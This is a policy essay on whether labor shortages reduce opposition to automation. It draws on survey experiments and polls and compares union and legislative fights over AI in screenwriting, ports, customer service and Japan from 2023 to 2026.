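Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, ran an experiment similar to the one above, but about the cause of layoffs instead of a shortage. In August and September 2022, 2,977 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, read about a food manufacturer that was about to lay off 20 percent of its more than 100,000 workers. One group read only that the company was restructuring. In another group's version, a spokesperson also said that new technology was more efficient and that the company would "automate part of our production with machines". In both versions, many employees would probably become unemployed or have to take lower-paid jobs.

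In Ladreit's survey, telling people that machines had caused layoffs hardly changed what they wanted the government to do. Support for retraining and financial help rose by 0.002 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), support for taxing and regulating firms rose by 0.03, and support for tariffs and limits on immigration fell by 0.03. Chance could easily produce differences this small, and Ladreit had designed the survey to detect effects of at least 0.13. One reason may be that most people already wanted to help, since about 75 percent of respondents supported retraining and financial assistance after reading about layoffs with no stated cause.

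Ladreit also asked respondents to choose between two statements from a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. One was that firms are justified in replacing people with robots and computers if they get better work at a lower cost. The other was that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace, even if machines are better and cheaper. Of those who read the story with no cause, 35.7 percent chose the first statement. The automation story raised this by 4.2 percentage points, to about 40 percent. The small rise fits Ladreit's conclusion that Americans do not see automation as particularly unfair, but most respondents still preferred limits.

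The rise may have little to do with robots. The second story gave readers a reason for the layoffs, while the first had only a vague phrase about restructuring. Perhaps any plausible reason makes a layoff look a little more justified. To show that the shortage itself has an effect, a study should compare it with another reason, such as saving money, as well as with no reason at all.

The automation story made people slightly more pessimistic about what technology does to American workers, by 0.08 standard deviations, but not about what it does to their own jobs. Pew had found the same contrast in 2017. This limits how much the shortage argument can sway the general public, because it reassures people that machines will not take their jobs, and most people already did not feel threatened.

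People with reason to fear automation may react differently. Among respondents without a college degree, the automation story raised support for higher taxes on firms by 0.16 standard deviations, while among those with a two-year or four-year degree it lowered support by roughly 0.09. Ladreit checked many subgroups, so some differences like this could arise by chance, but the direction makes sense because the layoffs in the story were at a factory.

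When the story gave no cause for the layoffs, respondents who said they had once lost a job to a machine favored tariffs and limits on immigration more than others did, by 0.41 standard deviations. When the story gave automation as the cause, the gap fell to 0.20, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Ladreit suspects that some displaced workers blame foreigners for job losses caused by machines, which might help explain why regions with more robots moved towards nationalist parties. The evidence is thin, because the fall from 0.41 to 0.20 is only about as large as its standard error. If Ladreit is right, though, a lot of the anger about automation is directed at foreigners instead of the employers who bought the machines, and arguments about vacancies would not reduce it.

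Earlier American experiments also found weak reactions. Ladreit reports that in Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), stories about job losses from foreign trade led to strong demands for protection, but stories about job losses from automation did not. Wu (2022) found that reading about automation did not change average views on trade or immigration, but did make people more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology. Ladreit found that the automation story made people less keen on limits. The results may differ because Wu compared people who read about automation with people who read about no job losses, while Ladreit compared two groups who had both read about layoffs. Job losses may make people want limits on machines, even if they think efficiency is a better justification for layoffs than restructuring.

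### Three versions of a politician's speech

The largest experiment tested general claims about what AI will do to the economy. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Only 24 percent picked the right description of how chatbots work from a list of three, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Yet 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 61 percent expected the same of industrial robots.

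The control group, about 29 percent of the sample, read nothing further. The others read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, gave both sets of effects and made both promises. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave reasons, and chose whether to support one of three Change.org petitions. The table shows how far each statement moved answers from the control group's, in percentage points.

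| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition.

Like the optimistic statement, the shortage argument includes the claim that machines will not take workers' jobs. If it had the same effect, it would reduce the demand for intervention from 64 percent to about 61 percent. Researchers would need more than 5,000 readers per story to be reasonably sure of detecting a change that small. The shortage argument might have a larger effect because it is about a particular job and gives a reason, while a politician's promise of new jobs is easy to doubt.

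The optimistic statement changed the reasons people gave. The share who argued for leaving AI to the market rose by 8.3 points, about three times as much as the demand for intervention fell. Apparently people can repeat a favorable argument they have learned without changing their minds about what the government should do. The drop in demand for intervention came entirely from respondents who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs at the start, so the statement reached people who disagreed with it.

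People who had read the optimistic statement were no more willing to sign the petition in favor of AI, but they were 2.3 points less willing to sign the pessimistic one. This suggests that such an argument could also help an employer by reducing the number of people who join a campaign against a machine, even if it does not make the public like the machine.

In public debate, however, someone usually answers the employer. The balanced statement comes closest to such a debate because it gave readers both good and bad news. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, much closer to the effect of the pessimistic statement than the optimistic one. If the shortage argument works the same way, it would be most persuasive before opponents respond. A hospital might win support by saying that it cannot find nurses, then lose that support when the nurses explain why they left.

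### Jobs that people would not give to AI

Some people oppose automating a job for reasons unrelated to who loses it. Simon Friis and James Riley, in a Harvard Business School paper of October 2025, separated doubt that AI can do a job well, which fades as AI improves, from a belief that giving the job to a machine is wrong however well it performs. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated each of their occupations once for AI as it was then and once for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people.

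With the AI of the time, the public supported automating 30 percent of occupations. With the better and cheaper AI, the figure rose to 58 percent. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7, and found that about 12 percent of occupations remained off-limits. Market Designer's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post, lists scores from both ends of the scale:

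| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Each score is approximate, because 23,570 ratings across 940 occupations average about 25 per occupation. The wide gap between the two halves of the table is more reliable than the order within each half. The replacement of switchboard operators led to congressional hearings in the 1930s. Today hardly anyone minds a machine doing the work, though very few people still have the job.

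According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the occupations in which people refuse automation involve care, emotional work, public speaking or spiritual leadership. They do not all have a shortage of workers, and nobody proposes to automate athletes to fill vacancies, for example. But employers and governments do say they need machines in care because staff are hard to find. Friis and Riley name care as one of the refused kinds of work, and many people think replacing staff there would be wrong. By contrast, people accept machines as file clerks and cashiers because the machines are better or cheaper, and employers hardly need to mention a shortage.

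*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), an American survey on the moral acceptability of many uses of AI, found similar attitudes to elder care. A robot that keeps an elderly parent company and helps them wash scored 2.82, about the same as letting AI make hiring decisions with no human review (2.73) and well below letting it assess employees' performance (3.64). The question describes an adult child relying on the robot, so some of the disapproval may be about neglecting a parent.

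The shortage argument might still have some force in care, where the alternative to a machine may be no carer at all. Friis and Riley's participants imagined an AI that outperformed the human worker, not one that looked after children or old people for whom there was no worker. Someone who thinks it wrong to replace a good carer with a robot could consistently prefer a robot to leaving an old person alone all night. Asking people about both cases would show whether they object to the machine itself or to losing the human carer. They might also reject the robot in both cases and want the government to pay carers more.

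Most people also accept AI as a helper. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article republished by SUFE, a Shanghai university, reports that 94 percent favored using present-day AI to assist human workers. This may explain why Japan's subsidies for care technology have met little hostility. Bed sensors and record-keeping software help the staff on duty, and few homes have cut staff because of them. Most people would probably accept a sensor that a nursing home presented as help for overworked carers.

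People were neither in favor of automating the remaining occupations nor morally opposed to it. These make up about 30 percent of the total, which is the 42 percent that people would not hand over even to a better and cheaper AI, minus the 12 percent they morally opposed automating. SUFE's examples include bakers, sports medicine physicians and operators of nuclear reactors. The shortage argument is probably most likely to persuade people about these occupations, because they want a reason beyond AI being better and cheaper.

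The occupations in which people refuse AI tend to pay more than others and to employ a larger share of white workers and women. Friis and Riley conclude that public resistance could increase economic and racial inequality by protecting people who are already better off. Low-paid care work does not fit this pattern well. People may also oppose having a machine do a job without being willing to pay someone enough to do it, so a nursing home can have public support for human carers and still be unable to hire them.

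### What the polls show

Pollsters have rarely asked about using machines in short-staffed jobs, but they have asked about robot caregivers and driverless vehicles. In *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), Pew found that 59 percent of Americans would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative, and that 56 percent would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. These questions were about being a customer. A person could refuse to ride in a driverless car and have no view on whether driverless trucks should carry freight, though anyone who shares the highway with those trucks has reason to care about their safety.

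By 2026, Americans were generally uneasy about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought development was too slow. Our World in Data (November 2026) compared five surveys, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

This seems hard to reconcile with Friis and Riley, whose respondents were willing to automate most occupations if AI did the work better and more cheaply. But they rated other people's jobs one at a time, and the survey did not ask whether they would accept the automation of their own. Respondents could also accept an AI file clerk and still want AI adoption to go more slowly. The shortage argument will probably be more persuasive for questions about a single job than for questions about the pace of AI,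 because an employer can show that one post is empty, while a national poll covers all jobs, including those with plenty of applicants.

Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) suggests that some voters may see short-staffed occupations as places to work if AI takes other jobs. The firm surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and nearly 1,000 of them answered in their own words how people should earn a living and find a purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Many either described human connection and care as work that nothing could replace or recommended the skilled trades. Employers complain of shortages in both areas. For these voters, a vacancy in a nursing home could be a job for someone whom AI has displaced from an office, and automating it would remove that option. An employer who calls the same vacancy harmless to automate assumes that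 nobody will want the job later.

### Workers in short-staffed jobs

A few surveys have covered people who work next to automated machines. Their views are a better guide to what happens in a dispute than those of the general public, who can be relaxed about a machine in somebody else's workplace.

Hotels and restaurants were short of staff, and some were turning to robots for that reason. *Robot-phobia could exacerbate hotel, restaurant labor shortage* (2024), a Washington State University news release, describes a survey of 321 hotel workers and 308 food service workers across the United States. At the time, American hotels and other lodging businesses employed 9.2 percent fewer people than before the pandemic. The survey found fear of robots among these workers even though their employers were short of staff, and those who were more afraid were more likely to intend to quit.

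The survey does not establish that fear caused the wish to leave, because people who already dislike a job may find more reasons to worry about it. But if fear makes people quit, a hotel that buys robots because it is short of staff could lose even more workers. The survey also suggests that a labor shortage does not by itself convince workers that they are safe. They may expect the shortage to end, or think a robot will make the remaining work worse.

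Workers also worry about more than losing their jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that U.S. workers were positive about handing over 46.1 percent of their tasks to AI agents, even after considering job loss and whether they enjoyed the task. Among those with concerns, 45 percent mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability, 23 percent the fear of losing their job, and 16.3 percent the absence of human qualities. The shortage argument addresses only the fear of job loss. A nurse who does not trust a program to notice that a patient is deteriorating has no reason to trust it more because the ward is short-staffed, especially since fewer people are there to catch the program's mistakes.

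*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. They were positive about automation's effect on their chances of learning new skills and neutral about its effect on their job security. In an experiment within the survey, the prospect of a financial incentive improved workers' views of automation. People who make the shortage argument, by contrast, tell workers that they will not lose but offer them no share of the gain. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly. The nursing home experiment could easily be extended to do so by adding a story in which the home divides part of the savings among the aides.

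### From a survey to a real dispute

Any effect of wording may wear off quickly. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again a couple of months later, they found no remaining difference between those who had read the various statements and those who had read none. But some of the effect could have lasted undetected. With about 750 people in each group, the second survey could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points, and the largest original effect on the demand for intervention was 6.7 points. Donald Trump had also won the American presidential election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, which may have made people forget a politician's speech about robots.

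Employers can repeat an argument, as trucking companies did for decades with the driver shortage. Repetition might make up for an argument's fading effect, but a one-time survey cannot show whether it does. Over time, people can also check a claim against what they see. A survey respondent has to trust that 20 posts are empty, while a care aide knows how many are empty, what they pay and how many applicants the manager turned away.

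Survey respondents also act less often than they say they would. Almost 43 percent of Battiston's respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did so on the website when the survey gave them the link. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Disputes over machines depend on a similar minority who take part. A message that moves the average respondent by 3 points could have no effect on that minority, or could make them angrier if they think it is false.

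Riley has the same worry about the survey of occupations. "It's easy for respondents to say all this hypothetically," he told the Harvard Business School, but they may be less comfortable once automation actually starts. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) that points in this direction. Workers watched videos of an AI program doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation, and this affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistribution in general. A threat to people's own work seems to affect their views on the technology itself, while general stories about layoffs mostly did not in Ladreit's experiment. Workers whose jobs are being automated are in a situation closer to that of the people who watched the videos than to that of people reading about layoffs at a factory where they don't work.

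## Unions and lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

In a dispute, workers need a way to act on their opinions, such as a strike, a contract or a law. If a labor shortage reduces opposition, American nurses should have resisted AI less than workers whom employers could easily replace. Screenwriters and dockworkers are useful comparisons because both fought automation, though neither occupation had a reported shortage. Customer service agents had no shortage either, but few of them belong to a union.

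### Screenwriters and the AI first draft

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, went on strike on May 2, 2023, and reached a provisional deal with the studios on September 24, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. Writers feared that studios would use AI to shrink or replace writing staffs, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The guild first proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The studios refused and offered yearly meetings about new technology, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*.

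The final contract did not ban AI. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the terms. A studio cannot make a writer use AI, and must tell the writer if it hands over AI-generated material. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees. The most important term is that AI does not count as a writer, so a studio cannot give someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite.

Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could generate the draft with AI and pay a writer $40,000 to rewrite it, saving $60,000. With the rule, it owes the writer $100,000 either way, though the AI draft might still save time.

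By 2026 there were clearly more writers than jobs. In its summary of the 2026 contract, the guild blames "industry contraction" for reducing the number of jobs and straining its health fund, which became its main concern in the negotiations. It settled without a strike. Screen Daily reported that 90 percent of the 4,738 members who voted approved the contract. About 9,000 had voted in 2023. The contract keeps the earlier AI terms until May 2030. It also requires studios to notify the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the studios do not have to pay. The surplus of writers may have weakened the guild's bargaining position, though the guild may also have cared more about health insurance than about AI.

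### Dockworkers on two coasts

Members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, stopped container traffic at 14 ports for three days in October 2024 (FreightWaves, *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*). They returned to work after a provisional deal on pay, with automation still unsettled. In November the union broke off talks because the employers wanted to introduce semi-automated equipment (Angell 2024, *Zero automation tolerance*). President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders in December and came out strongly against port automation (The Maritime Executive, *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*). In February 2025 nearly 99 percent of the members approved a six-year contract (Schuler 2025, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*).

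The *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group, raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, or 62 percent. The starting wage is $30 from October 2026 until 2030, so pay for recruits is not evidence of a labor shortage.

Until September 30, 2030, the contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment (those "devoid of human interaction") and remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Cranes that stack containers in the yard may be operated remotely, but each needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, which removes much of the labor saving.

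For other new technology, the employer must notify the union, and the two sides then have 120 days to negotiate locally. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter. If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearings. The process can therefore take up to about 210 days plus the hearings, unless both sides agree to extend it. An employer that skips the procedure pays $10,000 a day.

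The union had rejected semi-automation outright, so this was a compromise. The previous contract barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing, according to Fortune (2024). If employers had no way to introduce the equipment without the union's agreement, the union gave up part of its veto in exchange for job guarantees and the raise.

The Pacific coast is the best comparison in this section because dockworkers there do the same work under a different contract. Their union may not interfere with employers' use of "labor-saving devices", according to the Pacific Maritime Association (2025), the West Coast employers' group. West Coast dockworkers have won large raises, but California's ports were the first in the country to introduce driverless vehicles for moving containers, which eliminated hundreds of jobs, according to Fortune. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New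 Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that autonomous trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators at one terminal in Long Beach. The difference between the coasts is not absolute, since all ten of the largest American container ports used some kind of automation by 2024, according to a government report cited in California Insider's *Automation Could Make or Break New US Port Strike Agreement*.

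### Customer service and the right to a human agent

About three million people work in American contact centers (Mitchell, 2025, *US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service*). Some have a union. A contract between AT&T and the Communications Workers of America (CWA) covers 9,000 workers in customer service, retail and technical support, and includes new job security terms (NABET-CWA, *AT&T Orange Mobility Workers Ratify New Contract*). But most agents can't negotiate over chatbots through a union contract, and a company can usually move their work to another state or country.

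The CWA's western district therefore sponsored a California bill, AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 28, 2026. The law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They may not pass off a chatbot as a person. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. Fines are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can sue.

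Supporters presented the bill mainly as help for customers. The summary in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) begins, "Generative AI chatbots have become increasingly prevalent, and everybody hates them." The committee cited a company's survey in which 81 percent of 594 consumers would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The unions complained that chatbots replace qualified agents, but they argued mostly that chatbots waste customers' time and leave problems unsolved. This argument gave three million weakly organized workers allies among customers frustrated by phone menus.

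Legislators weakened the bill. An early version gave companies only five minutes to provide a person, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The final law exempts telephone services that follow the state's utility rules, although the CWA is strongest in telecommunications. It also exempts hospitals' calls about appointments, billing and follow-up care, which are among the tasks hospitals now give to AI. The agent can be a contractor and need not be in the United States.

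The law protects jobs only to the extent that customers ask for a person. Suppose a company gets 10,000 calls a day and each takes an agent six minutes. Without a chatbot, it needs 125 agents on eight-hour shifts. If a chatbot answers first and 20 percent of callers ask for a person, it needs 25 agents. If a better chatbot cuts that share to 5 percent, it needs about six. The company can comply with the law in all three cases.

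Spain's stricter rule requires companies to provide a human agent when a customer asks for one and to answer 95 percent of requests within three minutes, according to Garrigues' *The new customer service law reshapes consumer protection*. Companies have until December 28, 2026 to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Impact of the new Customer Service Act* (2025). Illinois legislators considered only a requirement to tell customers that they are talking to AI, and that proposal failed in 2026, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

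Federal call center policy is mostly about offshoring. A Senate bill of July 2025 would make companies give 120 days' notice before moving call center work abroad and let customers ask for an agent in the United States (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section*, 2025). It was still in committee in June 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025). In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on limiting the share of calls that go to foreign centers (FCC, 2026). Such a limit could backfire on American agents, because a company that loses its cheap foreign staff might buy a chatbot instead of hiring Americans, much as tomato growers bought harvesters when they lost the braceros.

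### Shortage, numbers or the power to block

The table adds nurses and truck drivers to the three cases.

| Occupation | Evidence of shortage | Union strength | License | What workers demanded | What they won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters | None; jobs fell | Strong | No | No AI writing or rewriting of scripts | Full fee when a studio supplies an AI draft; no duty to use AI |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | None reported | Strong | No | No automation or semi-automation | No full automation until 2030; staffing rules and arbitration for the rest |
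| Customer service agents | None | Weak | No | Customers' right to reach a person | That right in California, at large companies |
| Nurses | Posts hard to fill; causes disputed | Strong in New York City hospitals | Yes | Limits on AI; enforceable staffing levels | Both, in contracts; Montefiore still cut twelve jobs |
| Truck drivers | Disputed | Teamsters strong in politics, weak in long-haul truckload | Yes, for human drivers | A person in every heavy truck | Two bills that Newsom vetoed; a lawsuit still pending |

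Labor shortages do not explain where resistance to automation was strong. Screenwriters and dockworkers had no shortage and fought hard, which fits the idea that shortages reduce opposition. But nurses fought just as hard while hospitals complained of unfilled jobs, and customer service agents, who had no shortage, put up little organized resistance of their own. Trucking is inconclusive because economists dispute whether it has a shortage.

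These five cases are a poor sample because the news covers disputes but not quiet acceptance. Machines have met little hostility in Japan's short-staffed care homes, for example, but they have also cut very few jobs there. A better sample would include every large employer that introduced a machine, whether or not anyone objected.

The number of workers explains even less, since the two smallest groups, dockworkers and screenwriters, won the strongest terms. There are about 120 times as many contact center workers as dockworkers in the ILA's container ports, and more than 250 times as many as screenwriters in the guild. What each worker stands to lose probably matters more. A dockworker on the top rate of $54 an hour who had to take a job at $25 would lose $58,000 over a 2,000-hour year. A call center agent who went from $21 to $19 would lose $4,000, and might have been planning to leave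 anyway.

Workers' ability to halt operations explains who won terms better than labor shortages do. Dockworkers and writers can shut down ports and studios by striking, and both did so before winning their terms. Nurses in New York also struck before winning theirs. Truck drivers could not stop driverless trucks by refusing to drive, because the companies that build them do not need drivers, so the Teamsters had to rely on politicians. Customer service agents could not strike together or prevent their work from being moved elsewhere.

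Explaining a union's success by its power risks circular reasoning, since any group that won can easily be called powerful. Comparing the coasts helps avoid this. Both dockworkers' unions can close ports, but only the eastern one had kept a right to hold up new machines. The western one had agreed not to interfere, and driverless equipment came there first. Power alone was therefore not enough, because it also mattered what a union had used its power to obtain, and the western union had used it largely for pay.

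A labor shortage can give workers more power to block automation, as it probably did for nurses, but it does not mean they accept the argument that nobody loses.

### Where union federations stood in 2026

American unions took different positions on AI in 2026. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that building trades unions, including those of electricians and plumbers, formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on building data centers. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, was pressing states to require human oversight of health care decisions and to stop employers from using AI to watch workers. The Teamsters wanted to require a safety operator in robotaxis and driverless trucks.

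Building workers gain from AI before it can do their jobs, because data centers need wiring, pipes and cooling. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, report that the building trades already benefit from the boom while other unions seek protection. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) finds blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly on opposite sides. It also argues that public opposition to AI puts construction unions in a good position to demand more from the companies on safety, job protection and profit sharing.

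Shortages have little to do with this split. Construction struggles to attract workers in some places, but the building trades support data centers because they bring work. The same unions might not support a robot that pulls cable. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at a Cornell University center in Buffalo, told Bomey that many unions support technology that comes with training and does not replace jobs. When it replaces people, he said, "they don't want anything to do with it."

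In Bomey's account, the companies answer the Teamsters by arguing that safer machines would prevent deaths in road accidents. They don't cite a driver shortage either. Safety is in one respect a stronger argument for them than a shortage would be, because it still applies when drivers become easier to hire.

### Japan's case for AI

Japan's government uses labor shortages to argue for AI as a whole. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated July 14, promises large benefits from AI "precisely because Japan faces serious challenges such as labor shortages" and aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The ruling party's *AI White Paper 2.0* likewise recommends AI-controlled machines in manufacturing, logistics and long-term care to deal with labor shortages. The government's plan also acknowledges concerns about jobs and widening inequality, especially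 from AI agents that can carry out a whole piece of work themselves.

Japanese unions have mostly accepted the need for AI and asked for a say in how employers use it. Rengo, the largest union federation, supported wider use of AI in every industry in its policy priorities for April 2025 to March 2026. It also wanted the government to quickly set up a body in which unions and employers would plan for the changes. It called for more help with retraining, including for workers at small firms or on non-regular contracts. Its president had already asked the government to settle AI policy through dialogue and minimize harm to workers (芳野, 2022, *第4回新しい資本主義実現会議「論点案」に対する意見*).

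The Japan Council of Metalworkers' Unions (2025) comes closest to endorsing the shortage argument, calling the need for AI obvious in a country so short of workers. But it also warned that AI could replace workers and help employers watch them, and that the clerical jobs most at risk employ many women and non-regular workers. A shortage of factory workers or carers does not protect these clerical workers.

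These statements came before the July plan, so they are reactions to the government's general approach. They are much milder than the demands of American dockworkers or writers. The shortage may be one reason, and another is that consultation between unions and managers is common in Japan, though far from universal. According to a 2021 report by a Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare panel, about 30 percent of surveyed firms had introduced AI or similar technology in the previous five years, and about half of those had consulted their workers. Around 90 percent of the firms that consulted said it had helped, for example by winning employees' understanding so that the introduction went as planned. Firms that expected trouble may have been less willing to consult, which would inflate the 90 percent figure.

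Japan has not adopted AI quickly, even though its unions are mild. The government admits in the same plan that the gap in AI use between Japan and other growing countries had widened by 2025. The OECD's *AI Use in the Japanese Workplace* reports that Japanese companies have more trouble than American ones finding people with AI skills, and it lists personal care workers among the occupations that use AI least. A shortage of AI specialists therefore seems to hold AI back in Japan more than opposition does.

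### How long each kind of power delays a machine

A contract can ban a machine only until the contract ends, so the dockworkers' ban on fully automated terminals on the East and Gulf coasts lasts until at least September 2030. The union can renew the ban only if it can still credibly threaten a strike. It is well placed to do so, because ports cannot move to another country and the ban keeps union members on the docks. The contract delays other new equipment by months, after which an arbitrator can allow it and decide how many people must work with it.

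Safety rules can delay automation for at least as long, and workers can benefit from them without striking. California's ban on heavy driverless trucks lasted for years, but a union does not control such a rule and can lose it in a single decision. Occupational licenses have delayed AI the least. They determine which people may do a job, and the laws that protect the title of nurse still let hospitals give a nurse's tasks to software.

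Other contract terms mostly change who gets paid. The writers' contract lets a studio use an AI draft, but the studio must pay a writer as if there were no draft. This reduces the studio's reason to use AI where it would hire a writer anyway, so it may slow adoption a little. Dockworkers have had a similar arrangement since 1960, when employers began paying $1 for each ton of container cargo that union members do not pack or unpack. Employers added two more such payments in the 1970s, and under the current contract the money still goes to dockworkers' extra pay and health care. Containers spread anyway, and dockworkers received part of the savings.

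California's chatbot law falls between the two. Companies can introduce chatbots as fast as they like, but must keep enough human agents for the customers who insist on one. How many jobs the law saves, and for how long, depends on how soon chatbots are good enough that customers stop asking for a person.
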